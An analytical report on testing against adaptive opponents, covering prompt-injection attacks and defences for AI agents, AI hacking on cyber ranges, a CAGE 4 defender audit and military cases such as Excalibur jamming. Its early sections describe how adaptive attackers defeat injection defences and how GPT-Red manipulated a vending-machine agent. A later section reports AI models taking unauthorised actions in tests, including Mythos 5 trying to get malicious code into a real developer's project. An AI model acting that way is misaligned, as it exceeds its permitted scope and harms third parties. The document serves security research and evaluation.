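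Adapting the attack weakened the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an attack, had held the fixed pop-ups to a 16 percent success rate on the agents with the extra page information, but the adaptive attacker raised this to 81 percent. On the screenshot-only agents, the success rates against two other defences rose from 61 to 88 percent and from 37 to 70 percent. All the agents used one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger model might have been more likely to treat the pop-ups as suspicious in the first place.

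Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair a detector by retraining it on their attack pages. Its failure rate against the fixed pop-ups fell from around 90 percent to zero, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from the same collection rose from about 1 percent to between 39 and 77 percent, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero failure rate is again a static result, because the detector was tested on the type of page it had trained on.

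### Training the attacker and the defender together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to get ahead of adaptive attackers. OpenAI trained a model to carry out prompt injections and used it to train other models to resist them. This follows the lesson from image classifiers that a defence should train on attacks generated during training. OpenAI applied it on a scale similar to the final training stage of its main models.

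Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web. The system picks one place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as a search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker tries drafts of an attack on the defending model and submits the best one. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out that goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Both then learn from the result.

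In early trials with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one type of attack. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders at once, so that it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. This is encouraging, because the simulated spammer and filter described earlier had cycled instead of improving steadily.

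GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues gave it several tests on material it had not trained on:

- They had trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole sets of tasks, including everything to do with programming. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of the time.
- GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios like those of the public contest, with the chance to try out drafts first. Fewer than 4 percent of the attacks succeeded, and the rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3.
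- Attacks that people had written for the contest did not succeed at all, apart from one that the grading system had misjudged.

This is progress against an attacker that adapts. In the same kind of scenario, GPT-Red had beaten the older GPT-5.1 more often than the human contestants had. GPT-5.6 could also keep the attack success rate below 4 percent without the extra protections OpenAI puts around its products.

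However, the tests favour the defender in one respect. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6, but it had not trained against it. In Go, KataGo also held up well against attackers it had trained with, until researchers trained a new one against the finished program. We don't yet know how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker trained that way. The contest attacks are a fixed list written for other models, so the perfect score on them is weaker evidence of security than the result against GPT-Red.

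OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and say GPT-Red has had less training with images, long conversations and jailbreaks. The tests also confined the attacker to one planted text, or a few files, in a place the testers had chosen. Real attackers might combine several sources or break into the tool that fetches them, which would change the rules of the test.

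### Whether the attackers are realistic

Critics often complain that adaptive tests assume attackers with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues do assume a well-equipped attacker, because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. The complaint has some force. In the main six-round tests, Ma and colleagues' weaker attacker got past PIGuard in at most 28 percent of cases on any model, while Nasr and colleagues' attacker got past it in 49 to 71 percent. The two teams used different models and tasks, but the difference in the attackers' resources probably explains part of the gap.

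But the strong attackers used little of what they were allowed. When the search program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The hardest combination of model and defence in the study took 110, and the program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, where the success rate was 26 percent after two rounds of revision and only 31 percent after twelve.

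Knowledge of the defence helped attackers less consistently than the complaint implies. Against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, it raised the success rate from 76 to 95 percent. But when Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt on PIGuard had failed, its success rate dropped from 28 to 23 percent, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that were less persuasive to the agent. An attacker can also practise on a system it knows well before approaching one it doesn't. GPT-Red rehearsed on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order a new product and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

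The tests are less realistic about failure, which had almost no consequences for the attackers. CAISI found that repeating an attack makes it more likely to work, but outside a test a failed attempt can alert the victim. Some defences that look worthless against unlimited attempts would therefore be useful if failure were risky. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people attacking one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 11.1 percent of attempts without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. That reduction could stop an intruder who expects to be caught after the first few failures, though it would do little against a criminal who can email thousands of agents for free.

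## Simulated computer networks with scripted or absent opponents

In most tests of AI hacking, nobody defends the target, so the attacker can fail without consequences, which makes its job easier. Testers mainly use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), they hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a security weakness, and the player has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network of many machines, the attacker has to chain dozens of steps, moving from one machine to the next until it controls the network.

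Both are fixed-rule environments, in which the tester sets the goal, the starting point and usually the weaknesses. An AI attacker often has no opponent, and an AI defender usually has a scripted one.

### AI as the attacker

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on both kinds of exercise. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level CTFs, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10 attempts, so the seven failed ones must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

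Earlier models had done much worse. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

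AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but only because it got stuck in the office part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on The Last Ones.

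AISI concluded from the April results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and it repeated this caution after the later tests.

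### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI answered part of that question in December with Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with many of the protections a careful company would install. Unlike The Last Ones, it contained no weak route planted by the testers, so a model had to find a way in that the range's designers had not intended.

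OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

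The test was still easier than attacking a well-run real network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons. The machines ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, during which a company's security team could have noticed the intrusion.

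AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have helped the models. That is a fair description of their ability on this network, but they could do worse on a network that someone is actively defending.

### Ranges with live defenders

Researchers at RAND had already asked for tests of that kind. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused a set of CTFs that they had earlier given to people. Those people had eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots, but almost never solved the harder tasks. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running the company's early-2026 models, solved every task in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and noted that attack-only tests leave out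 whatever AI does for the defence. They conceded that tests with active defenders would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender that could secure machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Without the defender, an AI attacker captured every flag on a network of six machines and on another of 30. With the most effective of three ways of deploying the defender, the attacker captured none in the hour allowed. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. On a simulated company network, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended speed and cut the number of machines it took by 45 percent.

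When a smaller, weaker model defended that company network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to replace the network's login details and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Much of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents, or CYBER RANGES, which sells such exercises. The two clean results on the flag networks also come from the best of three strategies, and measuring success by flags and captured machines leaves out any disruption the defender caused to ordinary users. But the design isolates the effect of a live defender, who sometimes prevented what would otherwise have been a total loss. A score on an undefended range can therefore greatly overstate an attacker's chances against a competent defence.

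Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect ranges like theirs to remain useful as AI improves, because better models will strengthen both the attacker and the defender. That is plausible inside a range, where the experimenters can give the defender whatever access it needs, but a company may be slower to let an AI reconfigure its network.

### AI as the defender

Tests of AI defenders nearly always include an attacker, but the attacker follows a script. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) report in *BlueSTAR* that their AI system successfully defended two live cyber ranges against attacks that included stolen login details and several intruders at once. The test used seven fixed attack sequences based on real intrusions.

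Researchers who train defenders by trial and error mostly compare them on CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network. A team of AI agents defends the network for 500 steps against a scripted attacker. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593. Two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the usual points of comparison because their makers released the code and the trained models.

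Rice, Park and Kwasinski's November 2026 audit, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, replaced the standard attacker with another script that they wrote by hand. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's fell from −136 to −843.

The new attacker has no new abilities. Like the standard attacker, it is a script that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on how far it has got on each machine. When the standard attacker first gains full control of a machine, it has a 50 percent chance of looking for other machines and a 50 percent chance of taking one of the two actions that directly reduce the defenders' score. The new attacker has a 95 percent chance of taking one of those two actions. It also tries to take control sooner and keeps returning to machines it already controls.

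A loss six times as large does not mean that the defenders let six times as many attacks through. The new script attacks what the score penalises, so each machine that the defenders lose costs them more, even if they are as good as ever at preventing takeovers. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against several scripts in between, which give some idea of where the points went:

| Attacker's action probabilities | Weight on returning to machines it fully controls | KEEP's average score |
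|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | −187 |
| New | None | −317 |
| New | 4% | −325 |
| New | 16% | −539 |
| New | 32% | −773 |
| New | 64% | −1,116 |

About 800 of the 928 points that KEEP lost came from the attacker's preference for machines it already controlled. Part of that loss arose because a more destructive attacker does more damage with each machine it holds, but a better defender would have taken back more of the machines. When Rice and colleagues gave KEEP a supervisor that could see exactly which machines were compromised and order their repair, KEEP's score against the new attacker improved to −328. A similar supervisor improved its score against the standard attacker by only about 12 points, which could be chance. KEEP may have been slow to recover machines even against the standard attacker, when the delay lost it few points. No real defender has perfect information, though,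 so the supervisor's result doesn't show how much of the loss KEEP could have avoided in practice.

Rice and colleagues picked this script because it left their supervisor plenty to improve, and they did not search for the most damaging one, so the sixfold loss is neither a typical figure nor a worst case. An attacker who tuned a script against KEEP could presumably do more harm. The ranking stayed the same, with H-MARL ahead of KEEP under both scripts.

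Smaller differences on CAGE 4 are much less reliable. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's random choices, which account for 89 percent of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so their order may be due to luck. Training adds more variation. After the researchers repaired a fault in the training program, they retrained KEEP three times from different random starting points, and the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

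The score also includes a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't list. The team loses a point each time a defender orders a machine restored, even if the simulator silently discards the order because the defender is still busy with an earlier one. KEEP and H-MARL check whether a defender is busy, but an agent built only on the documented information can't. Restoration penalties make up 41 percent of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and account for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Most of H-MARL's lead therefore comes from ordering fewer restorations, which may or may not be better defence.

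Neither problem explains the collapse under the new script. The drop is far larger than the random variation, and restoration charges make up less than 7 percent of KEEP's loss there. Both problems matter more for the published comparisons between defenders. The audit examined five of these comparisons and found that none disclosed enough to make its numbers comparable, so it ends with a checklist of what to report.

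### Weakly and well defended targets

Skills that AI models show on ranges also work on real systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's science department (DSIT) and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a series of workshops in which participants used leading models to look for weaknesses in the government's own published code. Across nine government organisations, they recorded 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model use. The organisations already knew about some of these weaknesses and had dealt with them, and people checked the models' work. Code doesn't respond to an attack either, so the exercise is evidence about finding weaknesses and not about beating an opponent.

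More direct evidence came from accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Siddik (2026) explains in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the models were working in another company's capture-the-flag environment, which their instructions described as an offline simulation but which was connected to the internet. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In a separate case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

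AISI had an incident of its own in late July. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into a real project. An outside user flagged the code as malicious, the developer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its work by October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

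*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents prove that models can act against real systems without anyone directing them there. They also suggest which targets are most exposed, but they don't give a success rate because nobody set out to measure one.

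Deliberate attacks took longer to increase. In late September Martin wrote that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and the NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This matches the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

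Success on ranges has therefore been a fair warning about weakly defended targets. A company with unpatched machines and nobody monitoring them is similar enough to The Last Ones that an attacker can behave there much as the models did in the test.

There is less evidence on well-defended targets, and it is more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy's protections every time, so technical hardening alone can no longer rule out a break-in by the strongest models. But neither Zero Energy nor the ranges of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included a human security team. The AI defenders' results varied from complete success to complete failure. In AISI's July incident, people recognised the malicious code and rejected it, an encouraging result, but only one case. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, expects attackers to gain more from AI because defenders can't yet use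 it as freely.

The NCSC's reassurance about good practice also applies only to the attacks it had seen by November. Many of those attackers relied on cheap open models, while the models that beat Zero Energy were among the strongest in the world and had their safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that when AISI published that result a week later, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

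## Weapons: trials, exercises and the record of war

Military systems have faced opponents with very different amounts of freedom, from a pilot in a simulator to an enemy army. The more freedom the opponent has, the more a result can show about rule changes, but the worse the records usually are. A simulator logs every shot, while many shells fired in a war land out of sight of the side that fired them.

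### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020 an AI program called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close-range dogfights. Heron Systems, a small company, built Falco for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest to test whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, as saying the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment".

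The most important limit was that Falco always knew exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving, whereas a real enemy would try to hide its position and movement. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) name this "perfect state information" in *AlphaDogfight Trials* as an unrealistic feature of the simulator, which their own laboratory built. They designed the pilot's virtual-reality headset to show him matching information, but a program can use exact numbers more precisely than a person can use a display.

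Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes other simplifications. The aircraft had no guns. Each did damage by keeping the other inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) long, so Falco never had to learn when to fire. The simulator also left out the Air Force's training rules, which forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from nearly head-on. Both sides routinely broke these rules. But the human pilot, call sign Banger, said that years of obeying them had made him reluctant to take such shots, and that Falco exploited this. That advantage might survive in a real war, since enemy pilots presumably train under similar rules. Banger benefited from one simplification, since he didn't have to endure the strong forces of tight turns.

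Only Banger was allowed to adapt during the match. In the fifth fight, Banger took the aircraft down to the minimum permitted altitude, because Heron's agents had hit that limit in almost half of their defensive fights in earlier rounds. Heron had fixed the fault, and Banger lasted longer than before but still lost. The five fights took about ten minutes in all, while the attackers that beat KataGo had the equivalent of years of computing time to practise, so this match is weak evidence about whether Falco had a comparable flaw.

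Later flights put AI programs in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In the first, in December 2022, the opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights therefore tested a series of programs that engineers kept repairing, as other teams had with Libratus and OpenAI Five.

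In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots on board never had to take over. This time the AI had to obey safety rules. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not reveal who won, citing national security. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such programs safely.

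Skill learned in a simulator carried over to a real jet, at least enough to fly it hard without an accident. But without a score, outsiders can't tell how much of the AI's 2020 superiority remained. The human opponent was also a colleague following the same safety rules, with no reason to jam the AI's sensors or bring a second aircraft.

Tests in 2026 gave the AI more realistic information. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62A flew 27 intercepts over eight flights using data from an infrared sensor. The target was a real aircraft, a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). An enemy can try to hide from an infrared sensor or mislead it, so the AI now depends on something an opponent could attack. However, an intercept only requires the AI to find a target and get into position, not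 to beat one that fights back.

The programme is still expanding. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine. The next step is combat beyond visual range, where concealment and deception matter more.

### Marines against a robot

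The Marines in DARPA's Squad X trial had more freedom than Banger, because they could choose what the AI would see. The story comes from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the testers challenged eight Marines to touch the robot without being detected.

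All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the eight looked like a person walking. They needed no computers or technical knowledge, but six days of posing for the robot had given them a good idea of what it could recognise.

This anecdote comes from one book and one source, Phil Root of DARPA. The account gives no detection rate for people who walked normally, so readers can't tell how good the system was to begin with. Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample. If each attempt had a 70 percent chance of success, all eight would succeed about one time in 17. Some of the Marines also worked in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts.

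The trial shows that a simple disguise could defeat this system, but not that today's systems have the same weakness. Scharre told Task & Purpose that it was no guide even to what AI could do in 2023. A modern vision model trained on far more varied images would probably recognise a person somersaulting. It might still miss a person hidden in a box, since most boxes don't have people in them, unless it detected that the box was moving.

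### When the opponent breaks the exercise

The Squad X testers let the Marines' result stand, but the organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 did not let the result of their exercise stand. This US military exercise cost about $250 million and combined live troops with computer simulation to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

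The US side expected an overwhelming advantage in information, partly from intercepting the enemy's electronic communications. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead. When the Americans issued an ultimatum, he assumed they would attack, so he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. His attack sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the ships and continued. They then told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defence radars where US forces could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The US side won, and the official report later conceded that the organisers had constrained Van Riper's side so much that the outcome was scripted.

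The organisers had a reasonable case for restoring the ships, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their parts and would have learned little from an exercise that ended in its first days. But the restrictions that followed removed the opponent's ability to choose, so the eventual victory did not show how the new methods would do against an enemy free to choose. The most informative result was the loss of the ships, which the organisers cancelled. No AI took part, but anyone testing an AI system can make the same mistake by ruling out an attack because it spoils the rest of the test.

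A similar, more recent example is NATO's Hedgehog exercise in 2025, in which Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy. They "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and effectively put two battalions out of action in a day, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The operators used tactics from an ongoing war that a NATO unit playing the enemy might not have thought of. However, the losses were simulated, and one day's results don't show how quickly the battalions would have adjusted.

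### The Excalibur shell

In war, no organisers can stop an enemy from changing the rules. Russia's jamming of Excalibur, an American artillery shell, is a clear example of what such an enemy can do to a sensor. The shell steers itself towards map coordinates using signals from GPS satellites. The jamming attacked only its ability to find its position and did not affect its explosive, fins or range. Excalibur is not a learning system, so its record can't show how well AI copes with surprises.

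The US Army tested a new version of the Excalibur artillery shell at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. In *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged it effective and 97 percent reliable, above the 90 percent the Army had required. The Army also wanted shells to land within 10 metres of the aim point. The median miss was 2 metres overall, and 3.7 metres for shells fired from 32 kilometres away without jamming.

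DOT&E reports that the shell achieved the required accuracy with or without jamming. The published assessment doesn't give the strength of the jamming or the number and positions of the jammers. Whatever those details were, the testers had chosen the jamming in advance, so the test was static.

Ukraine later used the Excalibur shell against an opponent who could choose how to jam it. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times report, describes data on nearly 3,000 of the shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from 55 percent in January to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August. The cost of each successful hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

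Jamming works because GPS signals are extremely weak after travelling 20,200 kilometres from the satellites. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, by the electronic-warfare analyst Thomas Withington, compares them with the signal from the Zhitel, a Russian truck-mounted jammer with a range of up to 30 kilometres. The rough figures in the article imply that even at that distance, with nothing in the way, the jamming arrives more than ten million times as strong as the GPS signal. Encryption prevents a receiver from accepting a false signal, but doesn't help it detect the true one through that much noise.

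A receiver can counter jamming by blocking signals from the jammer's direction and using satellites elsewhere in the sky, though the enemy can respond by placing jammers on several sides. A weapon can also fall back on inertial guidance, which works out its position from its own movements. For the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, this increases the expected miss from about 5 metres to as much as 30. A large bomb may still destroy its target at that distance, but an artillery shell aimed at a single gun probably won't. A powerful jammer also gives away its position, so artillery can destroy it.

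The fall from 55 to 6 percent probably overstates the effect of jamming. The Washington Post saw confidential Ukrainian assessments that blamed jamming for a similar drop, from over 50 percent to under 10. The Post also reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end of the period and that observers did not see where many of them landed. If the figures count unobserved shells as misses, a shortage of observers would lower the hit rate even with no change in accuracy. For example, if observers saw only a fifth of the shells land and confirmed hits with 6 percent of all shells, the hit rate among the shells they saw would be 30 percent.

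Some guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective, and the Post's sources could not explain why. Something other than jamming may therefore have contributed, such as a change in targets or in how crews used the shells. Excalibur also needs time-consuming calculations and programming before each shot. Even in its best month, its confirmed hit rate was far below what the 2014 test would suggest. Ordinary wartime difficulties may account for much of that initial shortfall.

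Still, there is strong evidence that jamming made the shell much less effective. The mechanism is well understood, and the Pentagon acknowledged the threat. Ukrainian crews stopped using the shell even though they badly needed accurate ones, and the United States stopped supplying it.

Other satellite-guided weapons did better. Ukraine began using JDAM bombs in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the JDAM's hit rate was lowest in July, but it was above 60 percent for much of the year. The GBU-39, a smaller guided bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time. The Ukrainian assessments ended in April 2024, so Russia had at most a few months to respond to the GBU-39, and Ukrainian officials expected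 the weapons that were working then to become less effective within a year.

### AI guidance for the last stretch of flight

AI helped with a similar problem in small attack drones. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching live video from the drone. The pilot needs a radio link all the way to the target, and Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that break the link within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal as the drone descends.

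CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explains the solution. The pilot flies towards the target as usual, finds it on the screen and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then takes over. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another steers, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The module costs $50 to $100. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs the radio link that the jammer would break.

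A human chooses the target, and the AI flies the drone only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, Bondar says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Because the AI only has to track a patch of the image for a short time, without interpreting the battlefield or predicting what the enemy will do, the enemy has fewer ways to interfere.

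CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If those figures are right, this is one of the clearest cases of AI improving a weapon's performance against an enemy who was trying to stop it.

How much guidance improves the odds depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, guidance that hits 70 to 80 percent of the time would improve the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5, instead of the three or four that CSIS gives for drones in general. A "hit" also means only that the drone will probably strike the tank or trench, not necessarily at a spot where it can destroy the target.

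The figures come from a report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, who want allies to pay for more of the systems, and with the Ukrainian and American manufacturers that sell them. Both groups have a reason to overstate how well the systems work. If the Excalibur figures are biased, they probably understate the weapon's performance, because Ukrainian officials told the Post that they hoped to draw attention to weapons that needed fixing.

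The drone figures also don't come from a controlled comparison. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million in total, although Bondar thinks the true number may have been much higher. If commanders gave the first ones to their best units, or saved them for targets in open ground, those drones would have had a higher hit rate even if the guidance did nothing. Units were also moving from 7-inch drones to larger ones with longer range, and the guidance modules often required a better camera, which would help a human pilot too. An army could separate these effects by switching the guidance on at random in half of a batch of otherwise identical drones, but few commanders would accept fewer hits during a war to get cleaner data.

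Other evidence from the same period was much less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale by June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said it worked fairly well on long-range fixed-wing aircraft, but drones with cheap FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres and struggled to follow moving ones. CSIS had reported an average range of one kilometre in combat. The difference matters because a drone that can lock on only at close range may already be within the jammer's reach when it does.

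A Russian Lancet drone had similar trouble in a video published in January 2024. It locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Neither this video nor the many published videos of successful strikes can establish how often the Lancet fails, because whoever publishes them chooses which ones to show.

CSIS also describes a test result that carried over to combat. In 2024 the American company Shield AI brought its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to a Ukrainian test range, where it kept working while seven powerful jammers operated at once. Its software estimates its position from cameras and motion sensors when GPS fails. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence missile battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. This was only one mission, and the company's engineers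 were on hand.

By 2026 AI guidance was in wide use on at least one type of drone. RSIS describes Ukrainian drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on Russian supply trucks with little help from an operator. These strikes had been rising since January, and analysts counted 130 in May 2026. RSIS concludes that Russian jamming had failed to keep up. The author is a research intern working from public reports, and the hit rate is unknown because the report doesn't give the number of drones launched. But the growth in strikes suggests that the guidance kept working as Ukraine used more of it.

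### Russia's replies, and Ukraine's

AI guidance can fly a drone the last kilometre despite a jammer next to the target, so the obvious countermeasure is to stop the drone earlier. Russia placed jammers along the front line, where they could break the radio link soon after launch, according to the head of a Ukrainian drone company quoted by the Institute for the Study of War. The AI doesn't help if the drone never gets near its target. CSIS describes a partial solution, a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area.

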